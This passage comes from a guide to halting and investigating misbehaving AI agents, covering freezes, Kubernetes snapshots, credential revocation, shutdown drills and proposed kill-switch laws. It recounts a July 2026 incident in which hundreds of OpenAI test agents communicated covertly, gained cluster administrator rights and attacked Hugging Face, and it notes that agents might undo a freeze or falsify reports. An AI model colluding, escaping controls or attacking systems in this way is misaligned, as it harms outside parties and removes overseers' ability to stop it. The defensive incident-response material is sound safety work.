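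The operator cuts off the network first because the host's kernel can still send addresses that a container handed over before the freeze. Replacing the keys is urgent because a stolen key works from any machine, even while the agent is frozen. If the agent may have copied a key that signs other credentials, the operator has to replace that key too, because whoever holds it can make new credentials.

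Blocking the network before freezing the sandbox carries a small risk, because a program can detect that it has lost the network and delete its files before the freeze. Running both steps from one script leaves the program almost no time to do this. The operator can cancel any remaining keys once the sandbox is frozen. If blocking the network would take several minutes, it's better to freeze first.

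Responders freeze the agent before taking the snapshot so that the memory and disk match and the agent can't change either during the snapshot. They take the snapshot before searching for other copies of the agent because a power failure, or management software that restarts the sandbox, would destroy the frozen memory. The snapshot also helps with the search, since it may contain open connections and recent commands that show where else the agent has been working. A second responder should still start searching immediately, because a remote job may still be sending out addresses.

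Investigators should record a checksum of the snapshot, keep the original untouched and work on a copy. They can search the memory without running the agent. If they restore the agent, the machine must have no network access, because the agent will continue what it was doing and the snapshot may contain working keys.

The search has to cover scheduled jobs, forks, saved snapshots that other software might restore, and requests that outside services have already received. For example, if the agent has sent a payment instruction, the business has to check whether the payment has gone through, is pending or can still be stopped, as an opinion piece in Gulf News points out.

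Operators should delete or restart an agent last, because deleting it can destroy evidence and restarting it can repeat the harm. By then the operator should know which snapshot predates the problem, and should give the restored agent new keys.

### When to kill first

If harm is in progress and the operator can't freeze the agent or can't rely on the freeze, the operator should kill the agent at once and then save whatever remains, such as the disk, the conversation and the network logs. A rented service may let the operator terminate an agent but not freeze it. An agent with administrator rights on the host could undo a freeze or falsify the report that it worked.

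A freeze can also cause harm. If an agent's program controls a pump, freezing the program may leave the pump running. The operator then needs a procedure that shuts off the pump before or immediately after the freeze. A frozen program can hold a database lock that other programs urgently need. Killing the program usually closes its connections, which lets the database release the lock.

With many agents, the operator may not have enough storage to save them all. Snapshots of 1,200 sandboxes with 4 GB of memory each occupy 4.8 TB and take 32 minutes to transfer at 2.5 GB per second. The agents can stay frozen that long. If there isn't enough space, the operator can save the agents with unusual permissions and a sample of the others, keep all the logs, and kill the rest.

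### Forensic snapshots in Kubernetes

Kubernetes' forensic snapshot feature uses CRIU to save the state of one container. An administrator sends a request naming the container to the *kubelet*, the program that manages containers on each machine. The container software then writes an archive of the processes' memory and registers, the container's settings and the files that have changed since the container started. The feature has been on by default since Kubernetes 1.30, but it works only if the container software supports it.

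When Kubernetes takes a snapshot of a container, it doesn't notify the programs inside, and it lets them continue afterwards. That is useful for watching a suspected intruder, but an operator who wants the agent to stay stopped must also freeze the container. Some container software can't snapshot a frozen container, so operators should test this beforehand. If theirs can't, they can cut the network, take the snapshot and immediately freeze the container.

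The archive stays on the same machine, where a later reinstallation would erase it. The operator should move it to protected storage, then examine it there or restore it on an isolated machine with other container software. If a Pod runs the harness in one container and the agent's commands in another, each container needs its own snapshot.

Kubernetes' automatic repairs can interfere with pausing or killing an agent. Many containers have a *liveness probe*, a regular check that the program still responds. A frozen program doesn't respond, so with the default settings Kubernetes starts to replace the container after three failed checks ten seconds apart, which destroys the container's memory. Operators should therefore leave these probes out of agent sandboxes. If a controller keeps a certain number of Pods running, it also replaces any Pod that the operator deletes, so the operator has to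 stop the controller from doing so first.

Administrators often isolate a Pod with a rule that denies all its traffic. Depending on the cluster's network software, the rule may not cut connections that are already open, so administrators need to check whether it did.

### How OpenAI halted its agents in July 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents than one responder could handle one at a time. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that about 1,200 OpenAI test agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files when they should have been working separately. About 700 of them joined the attack.

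OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a test run. On-call staff advise that stopping the run isn't required. |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised package server offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
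| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the active runs of the test, blocks it from starting again and initially denies all outbound network access to the research sandboxes. |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the family of models behind most of the attack has stopped. OpenAI locks down the weights. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference with the main model and models derived from it. |
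| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another, little-used version from the same family. |

Stopping the run on 27 June would have caused little disruption, because it was a test that no customer depended on. It might not have prevented the attack, since other runs could have done the same thing, but it would have given responders time to look for them. OpenAI acted on 5 July but restarted the tests two days later, when the leaders of the response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. The agents were communicating again by 8 July. Operators should understand how an incident happened before they restart anything, even if they have fixed the fault that caused the alert.

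On 20 July, responders terminated six Pods the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. Terminating the Pods rather than freezing them seems right, because agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster and might have undone a freeze. Disabling the storage areas also mattered, because new agents could otherwise have picked up instructions left by those OpenAI had stopped.

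OpenAI also paused work that hadn't been part of the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. The version found on 29 July, six days after staff had reported everything stopped, shows that finding every copy is hard, even on a company's own machines.

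### What records the investigators had

Investigators could read the agents' reasoning, actions, final outputs and the messages they had exchanged. OpenAI reviewed millions of recorded attempts from training and evaluation. These records were especially useful because they showed what an agent had considered as well as what it did. Memory is more useful than these records for finding programs and keys that the agent never mentioned.

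Preserved files also helped OpenAI discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had stored files in an account at an outside company, and OpenAI arranged to preserve them before removing them. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the saved files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. If OpenAI had deleted the files immediately, it might have taken longer to link its agents to the attack.

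Rebuilding the package server erased the agents' message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but OpenAI had preserved the old storage. OpenAI later reinstalled machines it knew to be compromised. Reinstalling is a sensible way to remove an intruder, but it also wipes the machine, so an operator should copy the memory and disk first.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of attack.

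### The two and a half hours in September 2026

In September, an agent in a training run consulted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Diario TI reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that staff were unsure whether to stop it. They ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

Two and a half hours is about 257 times Control Room's 35-second maximum, and an agent that takes five seconds per turn could complete 1,800 turns in that time. But the comparison overstates Control Room's advantage, because the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide to stop. If staff had spent most of the two and a half hours deciding, Control Room would have saved very little time.

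A time limit on the decision to pause would have helped more. In August, OpenAI described a rule for likely violations of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With that rule and Control Room, the September run would have ended at most about 46 minutes after the agent's behaviour began, instead of up to 2 hours and 45 minutes. Diario TI doesn't report the alert's severity, so the rule may not have applied.

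The rule is good because it settles what to do when responders are unsure, but it still depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI says it is working on a way to terminate evaluations if nobody responds quickly, and its long-term aim is for severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. Under Control Room, a monitor can already send a stop order itself.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that agents can act faster than people can review their actions. Some automatic stopping therefore seems necessary. Because false alarms will occur, an automatic system should freeze an agent and leave the decision to kill it to a person, since the operator can usually undo a mistaken freeze. Another drawback is the computing power that monitoring requires, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use.

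Stopping an agent faster doesn't help if responders stop the wrong one. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is identifying in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Giving each agent its own identity and keeping good logs help with both.

### Official guidance and proposed laws

Governments have started asking for ways to stop AI systems, but most of these requests aren't binding. The most detailed advice comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published it in a blog post on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes two bills in the US Congress, and Gulf News describes an executive order by California's governor.

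| Measure | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC interim advice | Organisations can halt an agent immediately, and keep protected records of what it did | Voluntary, and formal guidance will replace it |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the technical ability to halt them | A bill, so not binding unless it becomes law |
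| Senate bill, announced in September 2026 | An "emergency button" to help shut down AI systems | A bill, so not binding unless it becomes law |
| California executive order | Experts recommend emergency shutoffs and independent checks that they work | Asks for recommendations and doesn't establish a shutdown mechanism |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person can interrupt a high-risk AI system so that it halts in a safe state | Binding law, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later |

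The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that operators may need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as stop its process. The NCSC wants them to keep the agent's transcripts along with access, proxy and network logs, if possible in a form nobody can alter. It also recommends naming the people responsible for each agent and running early experiments during office hours, when someone is available to intervene.

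This is good advice, and operators can follow it with existing methods. But an organisation could keep every log on the NCSC's list and still destroy the agent's memory, so operators' own procedures should also include taking a snapshot of the agent.

Article 14 covers only systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of certain products. The workshop's purchasing agent would normally fall outside it. The article requires a stop function but not a way to preserve memory. Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider must investigate a serious incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it mustn't change the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

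### Shutdown drills

An operator can't be sure that a stop procedure works without trying it. Homeland Security News Wire recommends *stand-down drills*, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it is inactive and can no longer reach any systems. It also recommends running these drills with teams of agents and giving agents no system access until they pass.

These drills should test the operator's controls as well as the agent's obedience, because an agent that stops when told in a drill may not stop in an incident. The workshop could give several agents a harmless task in which each writes a number to an outside test server every second. Someone who doesn't know the schedule receives an alert and has to stop the agents. The time of the last number shows how long the response took, including the decision to stop them. If the numbers continue after the sandboxes freeze,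 something is still running outside them.

The team should then open the snapshots on an isolated machine, find the last number in memory and check that the old keys no longer work. It should also practise restarting the agents. A drill at night, or with the usual stopping tool switched off, would probably reveal more than a drill everyone has prepared for.

### Stopping useful services, uncertain authority and distant copies

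A shutdown can interrupt services that people rely on, but operators can reduce the damage by stopping only part of the system. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that organisations should list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload its own identity, so that they can withdraw one workload's access without affecting the rest. OpenAI is building similar controls to halt tests by workload, type of agent or task. Some services are too important to stop even briefly, and their operators need a replacement that works without the agent.

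It may also be unclear who may order a stop. For an agent built into a vendor's software, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide. The vendor and customer should settle this in the contract, before an incident. Within one organisation, it makes sense to let anyone on duty freeze an agent but require more senior approval to delete or restart it, because a mistaken freeze usually does less harm than a mistaken deletion or restart. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return.

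A company can stop the agents on its own machines, but not a copy of the model that someone else runs. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today", and compared it to shutting down the internet. He recommends that organisations control their own agents and defend their systems against agents run by others.

Short-lived credentials help with copies that the operator can't find. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends them so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If a key lasts an hour and a missing copy of the workshop's agent can't renew it, the copy loses access within that hour. It may keep running, but it can no longer place orders in the workshop's name.
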